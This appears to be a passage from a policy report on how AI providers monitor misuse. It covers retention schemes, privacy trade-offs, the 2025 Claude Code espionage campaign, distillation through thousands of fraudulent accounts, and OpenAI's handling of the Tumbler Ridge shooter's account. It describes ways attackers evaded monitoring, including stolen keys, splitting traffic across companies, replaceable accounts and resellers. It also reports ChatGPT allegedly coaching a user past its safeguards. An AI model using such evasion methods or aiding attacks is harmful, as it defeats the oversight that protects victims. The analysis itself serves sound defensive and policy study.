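The customer also has a strong reason to act when it is the victim. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use stolen business credentials, which is hard to detect because each request looks normal. A bank would want to know if its key were stolen, partly because it pays for whatever the attacker uses. It would also want to know if one of its own software agents were breaking into its internal databases.

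A company's interests are less clear when its own staff misuse the AI. If a junior analyst uses a bank's account to write phishing emails, the bank's security team will probably stop him, but if he works on that team, he may receive the alert himself. If the managers of a small company are running the fraud, the alert shows them which methods the software detected, so they can change them. EFS then does more harm than good unless someone outside the company is also told.

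Economic theory would predict that even honest corporate customers will investigate too little, because they pay for the review while the harm often falls on someone else. Suppose an alert costs $100 to investigate and one in 200 is real. Finding one misuser then costs $20,000. A company will pay that to protect its own network, but it may be less thorough if the likely victim is a stranger in another country, unless it expects to be sued or to lose access to the model.

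An attacker may also split the work evenly among keys stolen from ten companies, so that each company's security team sees only a tenth of it. Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to compare accounts, but did not explain in its announcement of EFS whether the software compares traffic between customers when each holds its own data under its own encryption key.

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's rival system, Private Safety Processing, which works similarly but gives the provider slightly more information. Software analyses text held in the customer's storage. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

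| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | EFS with all options on | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's cloud storage | In storage the customer controls |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer | The customer, with category and severity to OpenAI |
| Who may read flagged text | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

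The extra signal works better against the crooked company, because its managers can't suppress it. But OpenAI must then decide whether to cut off a client based on a label, and an honest security firm may produce the same label as a criminal one. For serious cases, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, and to let its own staff read flagged text. Giving notice is fair to honest customers, but it also alerts any dishonest customer that its flagged text may be read.

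Anthropic could reduce the danger by offering EFS only to companies it knows well, and the eligibility rules seem to do this in part. It also requires most members of its vetted security programme to let it store their data, so it can still review most of the users with the most dangerous permissions.

### Leaks, reviewers and courts

The more text a provider stores, the more a thief can steal. If a company sends 10,000 requests a day, a provider that deletes each one after 30 days holds 300,000 at a time, while a provider that keeps them for two years holds more than seven million. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. The database held more than a million log entries, including chat histories.

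With EFS, no single break-in exposes every customer's conversations, but the security of each customer's conversations depends on that customer's own storage, which some will protect less well than Anthropic would. Someone who breaks into a law firm's cloud account could find a month of its lawyers' questions in one place.

Access by the provider's staff is a smaller risk if the controls work as Anthropic describes. But reviewers read what the software flags rather than a random sample, and that includes much innocent work by security researchers and biologists. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a company with 10,000 exchanges a day would have about 150 flagged each month that a reviewer might open.

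Courts can also demand any records a provider holds. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 the court told the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users who wrote them had no part in the dispute. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

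A court can therefore override a promise to delete text after 30 days. Securosis also warned European companies about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company. A court could certainly demand them in a suit against the customer, which would not have had such logs under zero data retention.

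Consumers have the least privacy protection. Neither EFS nor Private Safety Processing covers personal subscriptions, even though people ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages as well as their work.

### Self-censorship

Storing users' text can harm them even if nobody reads it. People who think they are being watched may avoid lawful subjects that could look suspicious. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The best-known measurements of this effect come from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet.

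*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over a 32-month period spanning the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Views had been rising before the revelations, but then dropped by nearly 30% and continued to decline. Reading these articles was legal, and most readers were presumably students, journalists or people following the news. Other events also affect interest in terrorism, so surveillance may not explain the whole fall.

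Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. People first rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskier terms fell after the revelations, by roughly two points on Google's 100-point index in the United States. This effect is much smaller than the one Penney found, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

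An experiment can rule out other events as the cause. For *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. Among those reminded, people who thought most others disagreed with them were less willing to give their opinion. But participants only said what they would do, and the effect depended on their views of surveillance.

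All three studies concern a government, which can imprison people. An AI company can usually do no more than close an account, so its monitoring may frighten people less. But people tell a chatbot things they would never type into an encyclopedia, which may make monitoring frighten them more.

There is less evidence about AI users themselves. Cisco's *2025 Data Privacy Benchmark Study* surveyed 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries. It found that 64% worried about accidentally revealing sensitive information through AI tools, yet nearly half admitted entering personal or non-public data. Many people who worry about privacy therefore use the tools anyway. The survey did not measure which questions respondents decided not to ask, and it provides little evidence about the general public.

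Monitoring is harder to use as a deterrent because of its chilling effect on legitimate users. It deters only people who know about it, and a warning that discourages a burglar may also discourage a nurse from asking which drug combinations are fatal.

The earlier comparison of screening and monitoring put privacy and storage at $1 per user, and a different figure could change the result. If the true figure were $9, monitoring would cost slightly more than screening before counting any harm. Since monitoring also stopped fewer misusers, screening would then be the better choice at any level of harm. Nobody has measured the figure for AI users, and it probably varies greatly, from almost nothing for a programmer fixing a website to a great deal for a woman asking about abortion where it is illegal.

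### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Providers can learn a good deal about misuse without anyone reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built for this purpose. Claude first summarises each conversation, for instance by its topic. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a short description of each group, leaving out personal details. The system then discards groups that come from too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the size of each remaining group and its description, such as "help with debugging web applications".

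In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In 2024 it also helped Anthropic discover a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did.

Clio is well suited to finding spammers because they need many accounts and make many similar requests. The burglar would probably never appear in its results, because the rule that keeps a lone patient's medical questions out of them also keeps out a lone attacker's requests. Anthropic says Clio's insights never concern a specific individual or customer. To ban the spammers, someone still had to trace the pattern to specific accounts, which requires records that identify those accounts.

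Google researchers developed a stricter version of Clio in *Urania* (2025). Clio relies on an AI model to remove private details, and the model might miss some. Urania uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a system's results would be almost the same without any one person's data. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means more privacy.

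The guarantee also limits what anyone can learn about a criminal. Suppose an investigator tests whether the published results include a particular attacker's data, and accepts a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. With ε = 1, no analysis of those results can detect the attacker more than about 0.27% of the time, which is 2.7 times the false alarm rate.

To trace individuals, Anthropic relies on its other system, which combines summaries of single interactions to find suspicious accounts. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) explains that a reviewer can judge a long history without reading all of it and can still go back to the original. The reviewer sees less private text than when reading whole conversations, but the provider must keep the link between the summary and the user.

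The two kinds of analysis can work together. A provider can use Clio to discover a new type of fraud, train a classifier to recognise it and then search stored conversations for people who have tried it. If the provider has deleted those conversations, it can catch only people who try it again.

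## A state-backed hacking campaign found after it began

In mid-September 2025, software monitoring Claude flagged possible misuse. Anthropic's investigators concluded that hackers working for the Chinese state were using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into companies and government agencies. The attacks had been going on for up to two weeks, and a few had succeeded.

### The campaign

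Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but gave no exact number. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstated the breaches, reporting that the group broke into at least 30 organisations, while heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* understated them, reporting that Anthropic prevented the attack.

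Anthropic's report does not give a start date for the attacks. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). That activity therefore began around the start of September at the earliest. During the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November.

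Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Graham thought one operator could do the work of a team of ten this way. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its reports.

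### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic described off-the-shelf techniques and published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that other defenders can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same complaint, and heise online quotes another researcher calling the affair "a marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up.

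Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He also conceded that people had done the hardest part, which was building the system that directed Claude. Anthropic corrected its summary the day after publishing it, because it had claimed "thousands of requests per second" when the true rate was often several per second.

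These objections are a good reason to treat the 80% to 90% figure as a rough estimate by an interested party, but a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks happened. The broader doubt about whether AI can do such work is out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a hardened test network without human help.

In this case, monitoring could help by interrupting the attack, warning the victims, improving later defences and deterring the next attacker. Anthropic's monitoring did some of these much better than others.

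### Interrupting the attack

The bans stopped the group from using those accounts, but they came late and could not remove any back doors already in place. By Anthropic's figures, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a few more to extract the data from a database. A whole intrusion could be finished within a day, and the group had up to two weeks. Anthropic also found evidence that the hackers had passed their access to some networks on to other teams.

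Most of the attempted break-ins failed, but Anthropic does not say how many failed because of its bans. If the group got into five organisations in two weeks, it would have got into five more in another two weeks at the same pace. The bans probably prevented about that many break-ins, unless the group carried on with new accounts or another model.

When a congressman asked why detection had taken about two weeks, Graham replied that the group was well resourced and had worked hard to avoid notice. Software flagged the activity, but people had to investigate before Anthropic understood what was happening.

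### Warning the victims

The case for monitoring is strongest for state-backed spying, which victims may not discover for years because spies copy files and leave the originals in place. Ransomware victims find out immediately because the criminal demands money. An organisation warned about spying can change its passwords, search for back doors and work out what the spies have read.

Anthropic could give such warnings only because it could see which networks the hackers had attacked. It could not have identified those networks with a filter that blocked some requests and kept no record of the rest. Anthropic now requires 30 days of logs for its strongest models, which would have been enough to include the first confirmed attack.

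The effect of the warnings is hard to judge because Anthropic says it notified organisations "as appropriate", without saying how many it told, how quickly, or whether any of them already knew. A warning also can't undo thefts that have already happened.

### Learning from the attack

Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking, began building a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier and shared its findings with other AI companies. But other attackers learned the Chinese group's methods, or at least arrived at the same ones. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) warns that the methods Anthropic described in 2025 have spread to every class of attacker the company investigates. Anyone can now download software that does much of what the group had to build. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking,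 probably more than the state-backed group did.

There is little sign that Anthropic became faster at catching people. The activist used stolen API keys for a month, and a criminal gang used one for about three weeks, both longer than the two weeks of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because stolen keys make misuse harder to detect and because Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report.

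Better safeguards on newer models may have helped more. Anthropic found no hacking operations on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. Staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's security skills, then gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. This made Fable safer, but the attempted copying moved to other models.

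### Deterring the next attacker

American courts can hardly ever try these hackers, because Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, but such charges pose little risk to officers unless they travel abroad. Belgium arrested a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets.

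If a state hacker has a 1% chance of ever being arrested and would then serve ten years, his expected sentence is about five weeks. The officials who give him orders risk even less, because they get the stolen information and can pay him to take the risk.

Suing is no easier. Unlike the burglar, the Chinese state could afford to pay for any damage, but American law largely shields foreign governments from such suits, and a court would struggle to collect the money even if the victim won.

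Another government can still expel diplomats, restrict trade or sanction companies that work with the hackers. Those measures also hurt the country that imposes them, and governments that do their own spying tend to be reluctant to punish it severely. Governments also need convincing evidence of who was responsible. Klein pointed to overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest China's security ministry, and hackers who kept office hours and took weekends off. He said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

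Exposure may not be much of a penalty either. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model when an American company would probably notice. She suspected that they wanted the US government to see what they could do. If she is right, Anthropic's announcement helped them do that. But this is speculation, and the group may just have wanted the best tool available.

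That leaves the account ban, which Anthropic can impose alone. Unlike a vetted security firm, a state-backed group loses only an account, which it can replace in minutes. Even replacing 100 accounts at $100 each would cost $10,000, probably less than a month's pay for the ten people whose work Claude was doing. The group could also switch to an open-weight model. RUSI notes that some now come close to the best closed models on tests of hacking skill.

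### Copying Claude through false accounts

A much larger group of foreign users accepts bans as routine. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude to train their own models. Training one model on the answers of a stronger one is called distillation. It is a normal technique that companies often use on their own models, but Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or allow this use. By Anthropic's count, the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

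Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on selling them advanced chips, so it has reasons to stress the harm. Its main safety argument is that a copied model has Claude's skills but probably not its safeguards.

Bans did so little because accounts were cheap to replace. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so if a new one costs $10, replacing them all costs $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange. Even if Anthropic were certain to find every account eventually, the expected penalty would be $10 per account, while the answers help to build a product worth far more.

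Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, businesses that sell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Anthropic named the three companies publicly in February, and two of them came back on a larger scale. It had counted 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot before then, and it counted 23 million between May and July. For DeepSeek, it had counted 150,000, and it counted 12.1 million in just 14 days of July. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the periods differ, but the counts suggest that bans and publicity did not deter either company. The largest copier was Alibaba, which was new to the list, with 151 million exchanges. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba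 accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Stopping someone who is copying a model by collecting its answers also achieves less than stopping a hacker who has not yet reached the database, because every answer already collected is useful. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then MiniMax had collected much of its 13 million exchanges.

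Anthropic has begun to limit what others can gain by copying Claude. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training other models, even when Anthropic has not found the accounts collecting them. Anthropic also tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban them together.

Legal penalties might deter the copiers more than the spies, because a company like Alibaba has customers, investors and property abroad that a foreign court or government can reach.

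### Whether identity checks would have stopped them

Anthropic did not ask ordinary users for identity documents until April 2026, so the hackers of 2025 probably never had to show any. A check would have made access somewhat harder, since Anthropic would have refused anyone with genuine Chinese documents and a Chinese address. But an intelligence service can forge documents, recruit a foreigner or set up a company abroad. According to Anthropic, even a business, MiniMax, set up a shell company abroad with no obvious link to itself and used it to offer access to American models.

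Resellers are a bigger weakness, because a check identifies whoever opened the account and not the people who use it. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Anthropic believes that one of those customers probably worked with the Chinese military.

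Anyone using a stolen key bypasses the check completely, because the key's real owner has already passed it. Criminals have also misused the checks themselves. One Russian-speaking group lured people into completing genuine identity checks for other online services, then took over the verified sessions.

Universal identity checks would still have hindered the copiers more than the spies, because the copiers needed so many accounts. At the earlier figure of $100 per stolen identity, 24,000 accounts would cost $2.4 million instead of $240,000. A large AI company can afford that, but it might struggle to find that many unused identities. In February Anthropic tightened verification for students, start-ups and security researchers, whose accounts copiers had abused most. The larger campaigns came afterwards, but copiers could still use other kinds of account, so this is poor evidence against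 checking everyone.

Stricter screening has a better record. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. The Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. But this screening also shuts out most honest users.

Turning spies away has a drawback too, because they may go somewhere the provider can't see. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect the hackers and share what it learned only because they had to use an American model. If they had used a Chinese one, nobody at Anthropic could have warned the victims. This is a reason to watch suspicious users a little longer before banning them, but only if someone is actually monitoring what they do. The organisations under attack might reasonably prefer that Anthropic cut the hackers off at once.

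### What company threat reports can show

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies whose models people misused. Their reports for 2026 cover many kinds of misuse. Anthropic lists hacking, political influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and copying. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and chat with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. A French advertising agency used it to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which hardly anyone seems to have read.

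OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert influence campaigns, including one OpenAI links to Chinese "cyber special operations". Google's researchers found state-backed groups and criminals using AI to study targets, deceive people and write malware. In May the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to using AI on an "industrial scale". Google (2026) had also seen frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models, so the practice is not limited to China.

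The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen and of how they work, but a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic says it picked notable cases instead of typical ones. Each company also sees only its own part of an operation, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that the same people may use several companies' models at different stages.

Above all, the reports count only the misuse that the companies detected. A company that finds 30 operations may have found three-quarters of 40 or 1% of 3,000. The probability of detection matters most for deciding how far to rely on monitoring, but readers can't calculate it from the number of operations found. For the same reason, a rise in reported misuse from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better detection.

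A company could also estimate its detection probability by hiring testers to stage attacks without telling its monitoring staff, then counting how many the staff caught. Or it could compare its records with the findings of investigators whom victims call in after a break-in. If those investigators found 20 attacks that had used Claude, and Anthropic already knew about five of them, its detection probability would be about 25%, assuming those 20 were no easier or harder for Anthropic to detect than the rest.

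## The banned ChatGPT account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. She also injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

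OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account about eight months before the shooting. The company reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. OpenAI noticed her long before she hurt anyone, whereas Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice the Chinese hackers, who had already broken into some networks by then.

### What OpenAI decided in June 2025

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's fullest account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her for breaking the rules but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time.

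O'Leary does not describe the conversations. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports that OpenAI's first public statement mentioned only misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". The *Wall Street Journal*, citing sources inside the company, reported that Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered telling the police.

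What ChatGPT told her is still in dispute. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, reported in September that the chatbot had advised her on how to get around its safeguards, and in November that it had helped her improve an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) points out that the September article does not describe its sources.

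OpenAI accuses the people suing it of quoting the conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company counts more than 1,800 times that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests and more than 500 times that it recommended professional help. Both sides could be right, since a chatbot can refuse most harmful requests and still answer a few that it shouldn't. The refusals also weaken OpenAI's position in one respect, because very few users can have received that many, and a simple count might have drawn attention to her again after the ban.

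### Where the process broke down

A flag prevents violence only if a reviewer takes it seriously, the company decides to act, and somebody with the power to stop the attack hears about it in time. Suppose software flags 80% of the people who are planning violence, reviewers recognise 75% of those, the company reports half of the ones they recognise, and the police stop half of the people reported to them. Together, these steps would stop 15% of the plans. Even if the software flagged everyone who was planning violence, that figure would rise only to about 19%.

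In this case the software and the human review both worked, and the process stopped at the decision. The reviewers may have applied the rule correctly, because an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, and Van Rootselaar may not have decided on one by June.

The rule of waiting until a danger is imminent was a poor fit for a company that bans users. It makes sense for someone who can keep watching, such as a doctor who will see the patient again next week, but OpenAI gave up its best chance of seeing whether her plans became more definite when it closed the account.

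She then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users failed to detect. O'Leary says the company found it only after her name became public. An identity check at sign-up might have connected the two accounts, unless she had used someone else's documents or moved to another provider.

A ban was also the strongest measure OpenAI could take by itself. The police could have visited her, spoken to her family and, if they found good grounds, asked a judge for a warrant to seize any guns, which Canadian law allows even when nobody has committed a crime. But they could not act on what she had written unless OpenAI reported it. Nobody knows whether they would have done any of this after a report, or whether it would have made a difference eight months later.

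### What changed afterwards

OpenAI has loosened its threshold for referring users. Reviewers who see a potential risk of imminent violence can now refer a user even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

She dates the work on these criteria to "several months ago", and Global News could not get OpenAI to say exactly when they took effect. If OpenAI changed its criteria before 10 February, it could have used the new ones to reassess the accounts it had already banned, and might have reported Van Rootselaar in time.

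Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted OpenAI to apply its new rules to users it had flagged earlier. After meeting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in March, he said the company would reassess those users and report them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) where the rules called for it. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. The company did promise a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and a report on its new systems. By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing its own report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

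Altman also wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, replied that the apology was "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

These are one company's promises, and no Canadian law yet requires them. On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act "responsibly". The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) says the bill would also put in place crisis intervention protocols for cases involving suicide, self-harm or violence. A protocol could mean anything from showing a helpline number to calling the police, so the bill's effect would depend largely on the details. British Columbia said the bill fell short of what the province wanted, and in September it asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code as well.

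CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, warns that lawmakers could miss the main problem by focusing on who may use chatbots. Restricting access does not determine what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

### How many people to report

A looser threshold for reporting users to the police catches more real threats but also sends officers to more innocent people. Because very few users plan violence, even an accurate system mostly flags users who do not.

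A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom are planning violence. Its software flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. If the provider reports everyone it flags, the police receive about 1,008 names, and only one in 126 is planning violence. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and at 500 million the same rates would produce about half a million reports.

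Human review can improve these odds. Suppose reviewers using a moderate threshold forward 6 of the 8 real threats and 2% of the false alarms, while reviewers who require a credible and imminent plan forward 2 of the 8 real threats and 0.1% of the false alarms.

| Who gets reported | Real threats reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are real | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
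| Everyone flagged | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Moderate threshold | 6 | 20 | 23% | 4 |
| Credible and imminent plans only | 2 | 1 | 67% | 8 |

The moderate rule leads to reports on four more real threats and 19 more innocent people than the strict rule, or about five innocent people per additional threat. Reporting everyone adds only two more threats and another 980 innocent people, or 490 per additional threat.

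Suppose also that each mistaken report costs $5,000 in police time and distress, and that reporting a real threat gives the police a 10% chance of preventing an attack. Moving from the strict rule to the moderate one then costs about $240,000 per attack prevented, and moving from the moderate rule to reporting everyone costs about $24.5 million. Many people would think preventing a school shooting is worth even the higher price, but most planned violence is smaller in scale.

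The higher price is probably an underestimate. If one user in a million is planning violence, rather than ten in a million, the price rises to about $245 million. Police who receive 1,000 names instead of 26 will also spend less time on each, so they are less likely to stop a real attack. On these figures, the moderate rule is clearly better than the strict one, and reporting everyone is hard to justify. OpenAI's new criteria move toward the moderate rule, but outsiders would need the company's actual numbers to see how far.

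### Objections to routine reporting

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists fictional, historical, political and personal reasons people write about violence, as well as dangerous ones. A reviewer who reads an angry teenager's messages has to guess which reason applies. If the reviewer wrongly judges the messages to be a threat, armed police may arrive at the home of someone who was writing a story or was in despair. Such visits can go badly, especially when the person is mentally ill, and a police record may remain after the misunderstanding is cleared up.

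A second objection is that reporting lets the state see private conversations it would normally need a warrant to read. If a law required companies to search their users' messages for threats, American courts might treat the companies as agents of the police and apply the constitutional limits on searches. The existing law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring services to report what they find without requiring them to look. But under a similar law on threats, a company could escape the duty to report by looking less. OpenAI is in court partly because its staff read the conversations and decided how to respond, and a company that had never reviewed such conversations would be harder to accuse.

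Civil libertarians also worry that a company's system for reporting possible mass shootings could later be used for reports about drugs, protests or abortion. Some governments would ask for that immediately. Reporting would also strengthen the chilling effect of monitoring.

Supporters of reporting reply that OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's messages, so keeping them from the police did not restore her privacy, and eight people died. They can also point to plots that tips have stopped. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), a US Secret Service study of 67 prevented school attacks, found that friends and classmates most often saw or heard about the plans. If someone confides in a chatbot instead, there may be no classmate who knows to report the plan.

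The objections are stronger against automatic reporting than against a narrow rule. A law could limit reports to threats to life, require a trained person to review each one, and make companies publish how many they send and how many prove justified. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. If a company discloses someone's information in a life-threatening emergency, Canada's federal privacy law already requires it to tell that person in writing. Requiring the same notice after a mistaken report would at least let an innocent user complain.

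The penalties would also need to be designed carefully. An AI company that faced damages only for failing to report users would report almost everyone it flagged, to be safe, just as a bank fined only for serving criminals would be overly cautious about whom it served.

### The lawsuits

Seven families of victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in Northern California, and 30 more plaintiffs followed in September, including teachers and students who witnessed the attack. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reports that they want compensation, punitive damages, measures to prevent future incidents and all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation. On 21 September the province announced its own suit.

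OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes a motion in which the company calls British Columbia's courts and jurors "best suited" to judge questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun rules. The witnesses and many of the records are there too. The choice of court could also affect how much OpenAI has to pay, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

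On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, for example of guidance on making weapons. OpenAI had relied partly on an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but she found that the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. If other courts decide that it doesn't, people's chats with an AI will have less legal protection than their emails.

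OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that no law required it to tell the police. It filed the motion weeks before a mostly unredacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on the motion or on where the cases should be heard.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company also says it could not have known what the gunman planned. That claim is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI employees discussed calling the police.

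### The therapist's duty to warn

In its motion, OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from a California case about Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student who told his psychologist in 1969 that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the campus police, who questioned Poddar, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

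The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas OpenAI has only text from hundreds of millions of people it has never met. But OpenAI has a complete record of what they wrote, and they may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a therapist.

Even a therapist might not have had to act on the June conversations. In California, a therapist's duty depends on a serious threat against an identifiable person, and it is not publicly known whether Van Rootselaar had named anyone or mentioned the school by then. The families may therefore do better arguing that ChatGPT itself helped her.

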